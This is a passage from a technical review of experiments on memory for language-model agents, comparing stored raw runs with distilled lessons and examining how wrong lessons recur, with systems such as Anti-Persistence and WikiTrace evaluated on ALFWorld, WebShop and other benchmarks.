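The third mechanism is overfitting. The group repeatedly gave a model puzzles from one family, then tested it on the same puzzles and on slight variations. Its performance stayed stable on the same puzzles but collapsed on the variations, because the lessons had come to describe the particular puzzles instead of the method for solving them.

Overfitted lessons are often easy to recognise. One from ScienceWorld is to test "unknown substance B" in a circuit before sorting it. The advice is sound for any unknown substance, but it is worded only for the one that happened to appear in an earlier run.

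Zhang and colleagues explain overfitting on their web page with a less clear example. GPT-5-mini was given a single puzzle, "recolour the largest object", and rewrote its lesson 50 times. The first version mentioned the maximum size. The last refers only to the maximum of some numeric attribute, so it no longer directs a solver to compare sizes. Even with only one puzzle, the lesson became vaguer instead of more specific, which looks more like the loss of detail in the ExpeL rule than overfitting.

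They attribute this drift to the fact that each update is generated from earlier generated text. Specific details are the least predictable part of a lesson, so they are the most likely to drop out, and each new version sounds more like the good advice the model would typically write. In a deployed agent, the lessons would also affect later runs, but here the runs were fixed, so the drift came only from the updates.

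A bad lesson does less damage if the agent is prompted to treat it with caution. The researchers used GEPA, a prompt-optimisation method, to improve the solver's prompt for a memory that had been through ten rounds, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt instructed the model to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

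### Which part of an update does the damage

A streamed update combines several operations, so the group restricted them one at a time. GPT-5.4 received 400 puzzles with correct solutions and had to update its lessons after each one. It then attempted 50 new puzzles from the same families. Without memory, its accuracy was 38.6%.

| Sees its old lessons | May do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| yes | add, rewrite and delete (the default) | 43.2% |
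| yes | add only | 50.0% |
| yes | add and delete | 64.0% |
| no | add only | 70.0% |
| – | keep the correct solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting old entries is the most damaging single step. The table supports this only in part. In the cleanest test, the model loses only the ability to rewrite and can still add and delete, and accuracy rises 20.8 points over the default. But hiding the old lessons from a model that can only add raises accuracy by almost as much, 20.0 points. In this experiment, reading old lessons while writing new ones did about as much harm as rewriting them. If the model may neither rewrite nor delete, the gain over the default is only 6.8 points, which could be noise because the default's scores had a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

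The claim holds up better when updates are less frequent. With eight puzzles per update, banning rewriting but allowing deletion still raised accuracy from 47.8% to 66.0%. Hiding the old lessons no longer helped, and after 200 puzzles the model scored 56% without them and 58% with them. This may be because old lessons mislead the model but also help it place new material. The misleading effect would have less time to build up over 50 updates than over 400. Rewriting was therefore the more consistent cause of harm, though not clearly the largest in the main experiment.

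The group attributes the remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, to information lost when a model first turns a solution into a lesson. A simpler possibility is that the gap comes from the difference between code and prose. Solutions stored as program code gave 76.6%, while those stored in ordinary language gave 70.4%, practically the same as the best lessons.

Song and colleagues found the same ranking of update rules on WebArena with GPT-5.6 Sol. Their system compares eight attempts at a task before it writes a lesson. With this step unchanged, they varied what the model could do to old entries:

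| Allowed changes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Add, edit and merge | 54.6% |
| Add only | 70.1% |
| Add and delete | 72.9% |

Rewriting made a helpful memory harmful. When a model rewrites its memory, it can alter lessons unrelated to the new run. If it instead deletes an entry and adds a better one, the remaining entries keep their exact wording.

### Forced and optional consolidation

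To find out whether an agent does better if it can choose when to write lessons, Zhang and colleagues gave it two stores in ARC-AGI Stream, one for raw solved puzzles and one for lessons. They compared three policies:

- **Forced:** the agent must turn new puzzles into lessons at every step, and no raw puzzle stays in memory.
- **Optional:** the agent may keep a raw puzzle, delete an entry or write a lesson.
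- **Raw only:** the agent may keep or delete raw puzzles but can't write lessons.

Agents given a choice (the optional policy) mostly kept raw puzzles and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps they generally solved more puzzles than agents under the forced policy, and agents under the raw-only policy did as well or better. When the solver could read only the raw puzzles from a memory built under the optional policy, it achieved nearly the full gain, but when it could read only the lessons, it did no better than without memory.

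This is good evidence for keeping raw records, but it says less about the harm of compulsion, since the forced policy also takes the raw puzzles away. The ten-run repeats give little support to the choice itself:

| Puzzles per update | Forced | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| 8 | 47.8% | 39.8% |
| 32 | 59.0% | 55.4% |

The optional policy was more accurate only with one puzzle per update. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which reports that agents with a choice were twice as accurate as those without one. Collecting more puzzles before each update helped more reliably than offering a choice. Accuracy under both policies was highest with 32 puzzles per update, probably because the larger batch made it clearer which puzzles belonged together.

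Another safeguard is to test an update before accepting it. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep a change to the memory only if it fixes the task failures that prompted it and doesn't lower performance on a separate development set. This requires tasks that can be rerun and scored, which a deployed agent may not have.

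### Where distilled lessons still win

Raw records did not win everywhere. Zhang and colleagues compared them with ACE, AWM and Dynamic Cheatsheet, using 140 training runs and 100 test tasks from AppWorld. They tried six selections of the records, from all of them down to 16. ACE beat every selection with two of the four models:

| Model | No memory | All records | Best selection of records | ACE with correct solutions | ACE without them |
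|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 73% | 73% | 76% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 70% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52% | 59% | 64% | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14% | 23% | 23% | 10% | 13% |

ACE won by only three and four tasks, and correct solutions helped it with one of those models but hurt it with the other, so these wins are weak evidence for ACE. But the comparison also favours the records, because the best of six noisy scores tends to look good. On WebShop with GPT-5-mini, for example, the paper marks AWM's average reward of 0.59 as beaten because one of the six selections reached 0.63, although the other five scored between 0.41 and 0.53.

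The case for records is strongest on ALFWorld. Over four repeats with GPT-5.4-mini, the agent solved 91% of tasks with all the records, 75% with ACE, 69% with AWM, 57% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 52% without memory. The training and test tasks are similar, which favours the records, as it did in earlier results on this benchmark.

For AppWorld, the records used in these comparisons were prose summaries of each run, which a model had written to save space. Summarizing a single run is already a simple form of distillation, so these results are stronger evidence against merging lessons across runs and revising them repeatedly than against distillation itself.

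Some compression is also unavoidable. In the prompt-length tests, 400 puzzles with solutions took up about 250,000 tokens, so about 1,600 would fill a million-token context window, and the agent would have to process them all again for every new task. Runs on websites or in code repositories are often much longer. A small selection of records can be enough. On WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini earned an average reward of 0.51 with 16 records and 0.47 with all 128. On ALFWorld, though, cutting the records to 16 lowered its success rate from 91% to 77%.

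## How a wrong rule returns after it is deleted

Zhang and colleagues kept the runs fixed when they tested repeated rewriting, but a deployed agent's lessons also shape its later runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (October 2026) describes how this can make a mistake recur, a problem it calls error reproduction. A wrong rule leads the agent to act wrongly, and the system stores the run. A distiller later reads that run and writes a new rule with the same mistake. Deleting the first rule doesn't prevent this, because the run is still in the store.

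### One rule through the loop

This example is invented, but the kitchen comes from the appendix of Wang and colleagues' paper. It has three cabinets, two drawers and a microwave in plain view. The agent's memory contains a wrong rule, A: "Before heating anything, open every cabinet and drawer."

| Event | Stored runs | Stored rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent has to heat an egg. It follows A and opens all five cabinets and drawers, then takes the egg from the countertop, heats it and succeeds. | run 1 (success) | A |
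| 2. In a much larger kitchen, the agent follows A until it reaches the limit of 50 steps. | runs 1 and 2 (failure) | A |
| 3. A maintenance step deletes A because of the failure. | runs 1 and 2 | none |
| 4. The distiller reads successful heating runs, including run 1, and writes B: "To heat food, check the cabinets and drawers, take the food, then use the microwave." | runs 1 and 2 | B |
| 5. The next agent receives B and opens the cabinets again. | runs 1, 2 and 3 | B |

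The distiller copied the habit from run 1, since rule A was not in its input. Run 1's success label covers the pointless search as well as the useful steps. Even if the system had written B before it deleted A, deleting A would not have removed B.

The loop can break at several points. The agent may ignore the rule, or the distiller may compare run 1 with a shorter run and recognise the detour. Wang and colleagues split the chance that a bad rule leads to another stored one into three factors. For one call to the distiller, q is the probability that it reads at least one run made with a bad rule in the prompt, α is the probability that it then writes a bad rule, and η is the probability that the system stores that rule. The chance of all three is q × α × η, which is 12% if q = 0.5, α = 0.3 and η = 0.8. This product is not a prediction that errors will multiply. α also includes bad rules whose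 mistakes are unrelated to the old rule.

### Reuse of the same stored text

In simple reuse, a single stored text misleads many agents, and deleting it removes the cause. Song and colleagues found a case of this on WebArena's code-hosting site. One task asked for the repositories with more than 100 stars to which the user had contributed, and the correct answer was "N/A". The distiller had access to this answer and wrote a lesson to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. Agents retrieved the lesson on three related tasks that did have answers, returned "N/A", and failed all eight attempts at each.

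A later version of the system hid the answer from the distiller and left out lucky successes. Its lesson gave actual steps: open the user's projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. With this lesson, agents succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the three tasks.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* tests reuse by intervention. Its experiment used retail customer-service tasks on which the agent retrieved a lesson that human annotators had confirmed as wrong. The agent attempted the same tasks with the lesson in place, with it removed and with it corrected, for 60 runs each:

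| Lesson | Runs that repeat the error | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

This is good evidence that wrong lessons cause errors. But the error still occurred in 30% of runs without the lesson. The memory was frozen, so no new rule could have caused these errors. The model probably tends to make this mistake anyway, or other retrieved lessons encouraged it. So an error that returns after a rule is deleted may have a different cause.

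### How good the evidence for the loop is

There is good evidence that faulty runs can lead to faulty lessons. In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection*, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates, which the task forbids. When the system rejects the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so the lesson still recommends the forbidden payment. Annotators examined lessons from retail tasks with at least one failed run. When one agent reflected on its own work, 22% of the lessons endorsed an error from the run. The share was 16% for ReasoningBank, 11% for the version of ReasoningBank that compares several attempts, and 5% when a third model wrote the lessons and the models that had made the runs all had to approve them.

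Evidence that a wrong rule makes an agent's runs worse is mixed. The retail intervention showed a large effect, but Wang and colleagues found almost none in a small test on AppWorld. GPT-5.5 wrote useful and deliberately wrong versions of the same skills, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks with each. It solved 40% with the useful skills, 23% with no skills and 20% with the wrong ones. The difference between wrong skills and no skills was about one task.

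Wang and colleagues offer only an association as evidence for the whole loop. They flagged a lesson as harmful if test runs that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than runs that didn't. They then traced each lesson's ancestors, the lessons that had been in the prompt during the runs it came from. In most of six settings, lessons with at least one flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 points, with Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

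The association has other possible causes. Agents retrieve lessons about a hard type of task when they attempt hard tasks, which they fail more often. They then retrieve new lessons from those runs on the same hard tasks, so ancestor and descendant can both look harmful even if neither is. The flag is also crude, because three retrievals are enough to assign it. If agents succeed 40% of the time regardless of a lesson, a harmless lesson retrieved three times has about a 65% chance of being flagged. Wang and colleagues don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they haven't checked the totals against the underlying logs.

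Wang and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would involve planting a wrong rule in one of two identical memories, deleting it after some runs, and comparing the rules that the distiller writes next for each memory.

### Where to interrupt it

One option is to delete everything copied or derived from the rule, along with the rule itself. According to *Always-On Agents*, deletion has to cascade to the logs, summaries and skills where copies of the deleted content survive. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes a system that withdraws everything derived from a deleted or corrected entry, then repairs what it can. This requires a record of what each item was derived from, such as the links to evidence that Lee and colleagues keep, but summarising often destroys that record.

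Another option is to lower η by testing lessons before storing them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that a lesson must do more than improve the task it came from, and that narrowing a harmful lesson's scope can sometimes repair it.

Wang and colleagues make η zero by storing no lessons. Their method, Anti-Persistence, stores runs and their outcomes, uses them to write guidance for the current task, and discards the guidance afterwards.

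### Choosing how to use past runs

For each task, Anti-Persistence uses past runs in one of four modes:

| Mode | What the system reads | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | up to five similar runs with their outcomes | the runs themselves |
| Imitation | up to five successes | action patterns and when they apply |
| Strategic | up to five successes | a plan with subgoals and ways to recover from errors |
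| Corrective | up to five failures and, if available, one success | mistakes to avoid, with reasons |

The last three modes each take one extra model call. To choose a mode, the system looks up the ten most similar past attempts in a log of tasks, modes and outcomes. It averages the rewards for each mode, gives more weight to similar and recent attempts, and adds a bonus for modes with few attempts. The mode μ with the highest score wins:

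score(μ) = r̂(μ) + c · √(ln N / n_μ)

N is the number of attempts looked up, n_μ is how many of them used mode μ, and c is 0.5. The average reward over the attempts that used μ is r̂(μ) = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i. The reward r_i is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the attempt needed an extra call. The weight is w_i = sim_i · γ^(t_max − t_i), where sim_i is the similarity between the two tasks (negative values count as zero), t_i is the attempt's position in the log, and t_max is the latest position among those looked up. With γ = 0.998, an attempt 100 places older than an equally similar one gets about 82% of its weight.

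The counts and success rates below come from a constructed example by Wang and colleagues, and the scores use the default settings.

| Mode | Attempts | Weighted success | After cost | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Strategic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Corrective | 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.34 |

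The system uses a formula to choose the corrective mode once every mode has some history. In the first three rounds it takes the modes in turn, and later it picks one at random 10% of the time. If the past attempts are too different, it uses the mode with the best overall record.

In the kitchen example, the choice of mode could decide whether the error returns. In corrective mode, the model would read run 2, which ran out of steps, and might advise against searching the cabinets. In imitation mode, it would read run 1 and might recommend the search. The system would discard that advice after the task but store the new run, including the search. Anti-Persistence therefore stops the reuse of stored lessons, but errors can still return through stored runs, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

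### Ten rounds on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of memory on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three backbones. Each of the ten rounds had 50 training tasks, followed by a test. The table shows average success after the last round, over three repeats:

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
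| Stored lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Stored runs and lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Stored runs | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Anti-Persistence | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence beat stored runs in all nine settings. It also needed the fewest model calls per task, at 9.3 compared with 9.5 for stored runs. Stored lessons still did better than no memory on average. Adding the lessons to stored runs hurt Llama badly but slightly helped Gemma.

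The lead may be partly due to tuning. Wang and colleagues varied γ, the number of runs looked up and the number of log entries looked up, using Qwen on two benchmarks, and their default settings did best every time. Changing γ from 0.998 to 1, which removes the preference for recent attempts, lowered success on ALFWorld from 96.0% to 88.7%. On WebShop, the non-default values gave 44.7% to 50.0%, all below the 50.7% Qwen achieved with stored runs. If the group chose its defaults by these scores, its main results are somewhat too high.

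### Keeping or discarding the guidance

Anti-Persistence differs from the stored-lesson memory in more than storage, since it also tailors its guidance to the task and chooses a mode. A closer test changed only what happened to the guidance after use:

| Backbone and benchmark | No memory | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
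| Qwen, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Keeping the guidance removed nearly all the benefit Llama got from having a memory. This is strong evidence against storing such guidance, but it doesn't show that error reproduction caused the loss. Guidance written for one task may fit the next one badly even if it contains no errors.

Another experiment suggests that wrong content isn't the only problem. When GPT-5.5 checked each new WebShop lesson before it entered memory, Qwen's success rate with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence as a fixed extra layer, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Perhaps the general lessons competed with the guidance for the current task.

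Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Memory*, chose nearly the same design to make guidance fit the task. They argue that a lesson written straight after a run has to serve unknown future tasks, and that the details it leaves out are lost. Their system stores raw runs that a model judges successful, and a second model writes guidance from them when a new task arrives. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles and no extra training, it solved 61.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 41.0% for SkillOS, which stores skills. Writing guidance late therefore seems to help, whether or not it also stops deleted rules from returning.

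Pruning stored lessons was less successful. Wang and colleagues adapted AutoRefine, a system that scores its skills by how often they appear in successful runs, and deleted the lowest-scoring fifth of the eligible skills every two rounds. Their version beat plain stored lessons in one of six settings, tied in one and did worse in four. The return of deleted errors could explain this result, but so could differences in how AutoRefine writes and retrieves its skills.

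Discarding every lesson removes the reliable ones too, so the agent has to work out the same good advice again on each task. Wang and colleagues leave open the question of when a lesson is reliable enough to keep.

### ExpeL on three newer models

The same study includes the most detailed retest of ExpeL, with very uneven results. Each cell shows success without memory, then with ExpeL:

| Backbone | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
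|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 29.3% → 7.2% | 33.3% → 38.0% | 9.4% → 5.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4% → 88.0% | 36.0% → 47.3% | 27.2% → 32.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.7% → 96.7% | 43.3% → 38.6% | 44.2% → 51.3% |

ExpeL helped in six settings and hurt in three. Llama's score on ALFWorld collapsed with ExpeL but rose to 42.7% with a memory that retrieved stored lessons, so the collapse doesn't reflect a general inability to use lessons. ExpeL puts every rule into every prompt, which may have been too much for this model. If Llama also wrote the rules, they were probably worse than GPT-4's rules from 2023. The study doesn't test either explanation.

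### Raw runs spread errors too

A memory that holds only past runs, with no lessons drawn from them, can still pass on mistakes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieve past tasks with their outputs, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, a tendency they call experience-following. This tendency helps when the old output was right, but it also spreads errors.

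One experiment measured the damage by replacing the old outputs in the driving agent's retrieved examples with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples, and when the memory stored every run, the gap widened as the agent worked through more tasks.

They then varied what the memory stored. The strict judge stood in for human review by comparing each output with the correct answer. The model judge was a language model that did not have the correct answer.

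| What the memory stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs the model judge approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Runs the strict judge approves | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

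The deletion rule here removes a record once the agent has retrieved it for several later tasks and done badly on them on average. It can therefore remove a run that was correct but makes a poor example. In the published version, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call these later results free quality labels, but they are free only if a reliable evaluator scores the later tasks. Deletion raised all three scores with the strict judge but lowered two of them with the model judge.

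In the 2025 version, a policy that also deletes rarely used records gains an average of 10 points over storing everything. Going by the printed results, the gain is about 17 points with the strict judge but between 4 and 5 with the model judge.

Keeping only successful runs would not filter out run 1 in the kitchen example, because the agent did heat the egg. Deletion based on later results might remove it, but only after several agents had copied the cabinet search and run out of steps.

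## WikiTrace: checking a lesson against the run it came from

Deleting doubtful lessons, or discarding all guidance after each task, keeps bad advice away from the agent but can also remove good advice. Lee and colleagues introduced WikiTrace in November 2026. It keeps every lesson and links it to the run it came from, so the agent can check the lesson before acting on it. They designed it after studying tasks that an agent solves without memory but fails with it.

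### Counting what memory fixes and what it breaks

Gain and Regression measure effects of memory that an average success rate does not show. To calculate them, Lee and colleagues run the agent on each task three times without memory, and set B to 1 if at least two attempts succeed and to 0 otherwise. M is the outcome of one attempt with memory.

Gain = Pr(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = Pr(M = 0 | B = 1)

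In this invented example, B is 1 for 80 of 100 tasks:

| Condition | Fixed (of 20) | Broken (of 80) | Solved in total | Gain | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun without memory | 6 | 6 | 80 | 30% | 7.5% |
| Memory X | 6 | 2 | 84 | 30% | 2.5% |
| Memory Y | 14 | 10 | 84 | 70% | 12.5% |

The two memories have the same average but different effects. Memory X fixes no more tasks than a rerun does, but it makes the agent more reliable on tasks it can already solve. Memory Y fixes eight more tasks than a rerun and breaks four more. Without the rerun as a comparison, X would seem to have fixed six tasks and broken two, even though some of these changes would have happened anyway.

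Such chance changes can be large. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected 133 coding tasks that their agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. When they reran the same agent on these tasks, still without memory, it solved 35.3% of them. Hajimiri and colleagues found similar variation on WebArena's shopping site, where a plain Gemini agent solved 54.0% of tasks in at least one of three runs but only 42.3% in all three.

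Lee and colleagues got their 9.7% baseline for Regression by scoring three more no-memory trials against the same values of B. They corrected Gain for chance in the same way.

### Why agents failed with memory

Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures across five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful run of the same task and looked for the step where the failed run went wrong.

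The judge could blame a lesson only if the agent's reasoning referred to it, or if following its steps made the agent depart from the successful run. A difference between the two runs alone was not enough. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same coding agent often diverge within the first few percent of their text and then take quite different approaches.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
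|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | A rule gave the wrong condition for finishing a lamp task. |
| The lesson was sound but didn't cover the task | 41 | A contact asked by text for an Amazon order and a payment request. A lesson about answering texts led the agent to send a confirmation as well, which the test didn't allow. |
| The agent misused a sound lesson | 45 | A lesson said that the items in an order can be changed only once. The agent concluded that an address can be changed repeatedly, and made a change that failed the test. |
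| The agent missed a better lesson | 28 | The agent followed a rule about searching contacts but not one about reading every page of results. It saw five friends out of six. |
| No lesson explained the failure | 171 | The agent topped up a Venmo balance before a payment, which none of its rules suggested. |

In 184 of the 355 cases (52%), the judge traced the failure to a lesson the agent had followed. Many of the other failures may be due to chance. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it three times in a row, but it still fails one in ten later attempts.

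The causes varied between systems:

| System | Wrong lesson | Outside its scope | Misused | Better one missed | No link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | 31 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 52 | 101 |
| ReasoningBank | 15 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 41 | 78 |
| AWM | 2 | 11 | 13 | 6 | 36 | 68 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without links | 15 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 24 | 62 |
| WikiTrace | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 46 |

Wrong lessons caused many of ExpeL's failures but very few of AWM's. An ExpeL rule makes a general claim about the environment, which can be untrue. An AWM workflow lists steps that worked at least once, so it is seldom false, but it may not specify where it stops applying. Of AWM's failures, 24 came from workflows that the agent misused or applied outside their scope.

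These counts depend on how a model interpreted what the agents wrote, and an agent's stated reasoning may not be why it acted as it did. Lee and colleagues had a second model check the labels in a later part of the study, but they report no such check for this part.

The 52% figure may also not apply to other kinds of agents. Chen and colleagues manually inspected failures on 76 coding tasks that their agent always solved without memory. They found 115 failures in which memory had visibly shaped the faulty decision or edit. The most common mistake was applying an old solution to the wrong component or stage, which is closer to a scope error than to a false lesson.

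*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) found much less harm in 8,000 coding attempts with three memory systems. A judge model identified 714 memory entries that agents had acted on, of which 421 helped and 16 did harm. The agents acted on only 0.4% to 4.1% of the entries in an average delivery, so the memory had little chance to mislead them. Success rates with memory stayed within 0.4 points of the rate without it.

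### The pencil and the vase

A source run can expose a mistake in a rule, as with the false ExpeL rule from the first section. That rule lets a lamp task end with the object beside the lit lamp instead of in the agent's hand.

ExpeL's distiller added the false part of the rule, "either on the surface or in your hand", while processing a batch of successful runs, one of which contradicted it. In that run, the agent had to examine a pencil. By the fourth turn the lamp was on and the pencil lay beside it on the desk, which should have ended the task if the rule were right. But the episode continued until the eighth turn, when the agent picked up the pencil.

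The agent that left its vase on the desk and failed had been given the rule but not this run. Shridhar and colleagues' ALFWorld paper includes a sample game in which the agent takes an alarm clock from a desk, carries it to a side table with a lamp, and wins as soon as it switches the lamp on.

The agent with the vase could have found the mistake by looking up when the pencil run ended. The success label alone would not have helped, because the pencil run had succeeded.

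### Three linked layers

WikiTrace builds its memory offline from runs that the agent made without memory. The memory has three layers:

1. **Lessons.** Each has a title, advice in one or two sentences, a statement of when the advice applies and when it doesn't, and the identifier and outcome of its source run.
2. **Diagnoses.** Each is a model's account of why one run succeeded or failed. For a success it lists the key decisions, and for a failure the likely causes, with an observation from the run to support each.
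3. **Raw runs.** Each is the unchanged record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations.

For each run, a single model call produces the diagnosis and at most three lessons. The model must not copy details specific to that run, such as numbered objects, into the lessons. Every lesson links to its diagnosis and raw run. Because the model handles each run separately, a lesson never mixes evidence from different runs. This rules out the misgrouping that Zhang and colleagues found in repeatedly rewritten memories.

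Lessons in WikiTrace can still be wrong or too narrow. One lesson, drawn from a successful ALFWorld run, is to turn on the lamp before bringing the object to it. The alarm-clock game shows that the order doesn't matter, so this lesson has the same mistake as the Reflexion note about the mug.

The system never merges, edits or deletes a lesson, so it can end up storing lessons that contradict each other. The agent has to decide which to follow when it needs one.

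### When the agent opens a run

At the start of each task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three past runs with the most similar tasks. It can read or search the other two layers as files, which doesn't use up any of its limited steps in the environment. Its instructions are to look at the source of a lesson in four situations:

- The lesson tells it what to do but not exactly how.
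- Two lessons disagree.
- The lesson came from a failed run.
- An action has failed.

The instructions also warn that the diagnosis of a failed run is a guess and often wrong, and that only the raw run is certain. They tell the agent to look for the one fact that settles its question, such as the format of a command, and never to replay an old run. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a similar choice for question answering, where a model answers from summaries if they contain the answer and otherwise switches to a slower research mode.

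In one example, the agent had to craft an item in PlanCraft, a set of crafting puzzles based on Minecraft. One lesson recommended a procedure, while another, from a failed run, ruled it out. The agent opened a successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, rejected the second lesson and solved the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links to the runs followed the second lesson and failed.

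In the three text worlds (ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and PlanCraft), agents opened past runs more often on hard tasks. They did so in 44% of attempts at tasks that the agent without memory had never solved, compared with 22% for tasks it had always solved.

Past runs seemed most useful when the agent was already having trouble. Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with the unlinked lessons on the same tasks. WikiTrace led by 10.4 points when the agent opened a run after a blocked action or because it doubted a lesson, and by 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. Its lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when a blocked agent searched for one specific fact.

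Judge models also labelled how the agent used the runs it opened. By their labels, the run changed the agent's plan in 43% of cases, most often by correcting a lesson. These labels are less certain, because the first two judges often disagreed and the final label was a majority vote of three. The agent also chose when to open a run, so the cases in which it did may differ from the others in other ways.

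### Results on eight test suites

Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on eight suites from five benchmarks: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, PlanCraft, AppWorld and τ³-bench Retail, in which the agent serves a simulated customer. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also wrote the lessons. Each system built its memory from the same training runs and then kept it fixed.

The table shows average scores, and its last two columns show the number of tasks that changed in an average trial. The numbers in those two columns are totals of the published counts for each benchmark, and they include changes due to chance.

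| Memory | Average score | Tasks fixed (of 172) | Tasks broken (of 649) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | – | – |
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 62 | 64 |
| AWM | 81.6 | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 66 | 53 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without links | 87.0 | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 113 | 26 |

Averaged over the suites, Regression was 4.5% for WikiTrace and 6.5% for its lessons without links. Both rates are lower than the 9.7% from rerunning the agent without memory, so the lessons helped the agent succeed more consistently on tasks it could usually solve. The three older systems had Regression about as high as the rerun's, or higher. Their Gain exceeded the rerun's by 7 to 14 points, compared with 27 for the unlinked lessons and 35 for WikiTrace.

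WikiTrace had the highest average on every suite, but more than half of its total lead over no memory came from the two PlanCraft suites, where it raised success from 72.3% to 93.3% and from 56.3% to 81.3%. On τ³-bench Retail it scored 88.2%, compared with 86.8% without memory, a difference well within the variation between trials.

The comparison also departs from the older systems' original designs. ExpeL ran without its pairs of failed and successful attempts and without the retrieved runs that had contributed most of its gain on ALFWorld in 2023. The agent in the vase task might have noticed that it had to pick up the vase if its prompt had included a successful lamp run. AWM and ReasoningBank, however, received correct outcome labels instead of a model's verdicts, an advantage they normally lack.

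The top methods ranked in the same order with GLM-5.3-flash as the backbone, which was tested only on PlanCraft and ScienceWorld. The agent averaged 71.2 without memory, 90.9 with the unlinked lessons and 92.7 with WikiTrace.

### How much the links contribute

Most of WikiTrace's advantage over older systems came from the lessons themselves. Without links, the lessons beat ReasoningBank by 5.3 points, and the full system scored another 3.2 points higher. The lessons drew on both successes and failures, included the conditions for using them, and were all in the prompt. The study doesn't separate the effects of these features.

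Lee and colleagues attribute the last 3.2 points and the lower Regression to the agent's access to past runs. But in the three text worlds, WikiTrace also beat the unlinked lessons by 0.6 to 12.4 points in attempts where the agent opened nothing. The agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those attempts.

Its instructions may explain this. The WikiTrace agent sees which run each lesson came from and whether that run succeeded, and it receives warnings about bad diagnoses. The comparison agent gets the lessons without their sources or those warnings. Caution alone can help. Zhang and colleagues found that a prompt presenting stored advice as a tentative hint improved results with an eroded memory. A test with the same warnings and source labels but no files would show how much the runs themselves add.

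WikiTrace as a whole seems to help agents avoid bad lessons. Failures from wrong lessons or lessons applied outside their scope fell from 26 without links to 13 with WikiTrace. Failures from misused lessons rose from 2 to 6, though these numbers are small.

WikiTrace also made lessons from failed runs somewhat safer. On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, both versions did better with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and best with both. But the unlinked lessons had the highest Regression when they all came from failures, at 9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld. WikiTrace lowered those rates to 7.1% and 8.9%.

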